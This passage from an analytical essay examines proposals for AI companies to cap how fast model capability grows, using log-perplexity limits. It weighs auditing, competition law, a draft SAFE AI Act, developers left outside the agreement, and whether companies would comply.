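Rivals can also punish a company that exceeds the limit. The company gains $4 billion in the first year, but if its rival then follows, it earns $7 billion a year instead of $10 billion. Two such years cost it $6 billion, more than it gained. This works only if the rival notices quickly and can catch up. If the new model speeds up its owner's research so much that the rival never catches up, the rival can't punish the owner later.

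The example assumes that both companies would rather slow down together than race. A company that thinks the dangers are small might expect to earn $11 billion from an open race, and would then have no reason to sign.

### Who would check?

Chip buyers could test what they bought, but only the developer knows the loss of an unreleased AI model. For example, the lowest point on Anthropic's curve is a system the company uses only internally. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the pretraining code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that a company had hidden.

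Some of the necessary inspectors may soon be in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

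In its review of Anthropic, METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that evidence was missing, even though Anthropic made heavy redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster. That much disclosure from an auditor might be enough for an agreement between rivals. OpenAI would not have to see Anthropic's training methods if it trusted an auditor who had seen them and reported that Anthropic was within the limit.

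Regulators could limit the computing power used for training instead, which is probably easier to check. But Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some of its most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each. That is far fewer than outsiders had assumed, so a limit based on their estimates would have missed these models. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase prefers perplexity to computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

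Even honest companies would build up what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang, because their researchers would keep finding better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. Suppose a limit holds companies at 0.70 for a year, during which they learn how to reach 0.60. If the limit is then lifted or someone breaks it, the next model could go straight from 0.70 to 0.60. Someone could also steal the unused methods. The overhang would grow faster if AI made research cheaper.

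Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, provided a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. They think the benefit of the extra time would probably outweigh the harm from the later jump, and that companies could tighten a weak rule once it existed. But they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build smarter AI despite the limit.

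### Competition law

The 1984 law that protected SEMATECH would probably not help here, because it excludes most agreements that restrict what else the members may research.

Antitrust authorities have acted against agreements to hold technology back. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American car makers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike those agreements, which exposed the public to more pollution, an AI limit would aim to protect people. But in 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' society defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would endanger public safety. AI companies might therefore be unable to defend a limit by arguing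 that it makes AI safer.

AI companies would have a better legal case if they presented the limit as a safety standard, because courts often accept standards that an industry sets through a fair and open process. In Kaplan's description of Pachocki's idea, companies could "individually" adopt common limits. A company may slow down by itself without breaking competition law. It takes a legal risk if it promises to slow down on condition that its rivals do too, but the limit is attractive because of that condition.

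Government involvement would help. Altman connects the perplexity proposal to the White House Accord, under which AI companies agreed to develop safety standards, but only Congress can change competition law. It could pass an exemption, or it could make an agreement unnecessary by imposing the limit itself.

### The draft SAFE AI Act

A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, put government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties without being told to. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the outline that preceded it, which two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published on November 19. Two rival bills would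 also create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

A limit on growth sets a rate, as Moore's law does, so it is a closer parallel than a fixed ceiling. If the regulator allowed log-perplexity to fall by 0.05 a year, for example, companies would take about 14 months to go from 0.76 to 0.70. They would have less reason to store up unused methods than under a ceiling, because they could use some each year. But the regulator would need a measure on which equal steps mean roughly equal gains in ability, and neither perplexity nor time horizons clearly provides one.

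Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for a federal law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei wants these to be a minimum that states could exceed. A month earlier, Anthropic had been circulating a much weaker draft bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might even have made it harder than it is today to stop the release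 of a dangerous model.

### Companies outside the agreement

A company outside the agreement gains customers when the others hold back. If an outsider took $3 billion a year from each company in the example, they would each earn $7 billion by keeping to the limit, no more than they would by racing each other. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore be fragile without Google and the other leading American developers.

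Chinese developers are harder to include because US law does not bind them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a US limit would slow them too, because the American models available for distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) would be less capable and the American methods available to steal would be worse. This seems right only for progress beyond the limit. Chinese developers could still copy American models at the limit, so they could reach it about as fast as before. After that they would have to find the next advance themselves, unless they stole methods that American companies had developed but not used. Stein-Perlman thinks such a theft would probably end the pacing.

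Amodei answers that the US has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He supports three bills on AI chips. If the US had an eight-month lead, it could pause for about eight months before Chinese models caught up, assuming they kept improving at the same pace. That might be long enough to test one generation of models carefully, but perhaps not to invent a new way of monitoring them.

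### Would the companies keep to it?

Both companies have recently slowed down, somewhat to their own disadvantage. OpenAI paused in September, and in late November Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, citing the danger of AI improving itself. Both have also published figures that help competitors. A secret breach would be risky because employees might expose it. A large training run involves many people, and more than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Amodei adds that a company copies a rival's good practices once a few recruits turn it down and give those practices as the reason.

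These examples show that companies will accept a delay of weeks when they choose its timing, but not that a company would obey a rule to hold back for a year while it had a much better model ready to train and a rival might be training one. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's approach is cautious enough even now, because its way of leading by example depends on staying in the race.

A short voluntary pause by the leading American companies seems achievable, especially after an alarming incident. A ceiling that lasted for years would need auditors whom all the companies trusted, which the chip roadmap did without for more than two decades. It would also need a penalty larger than the profit from exceeding the ceiling. The roadmap had no penalty either, and only governments can impose one that large.
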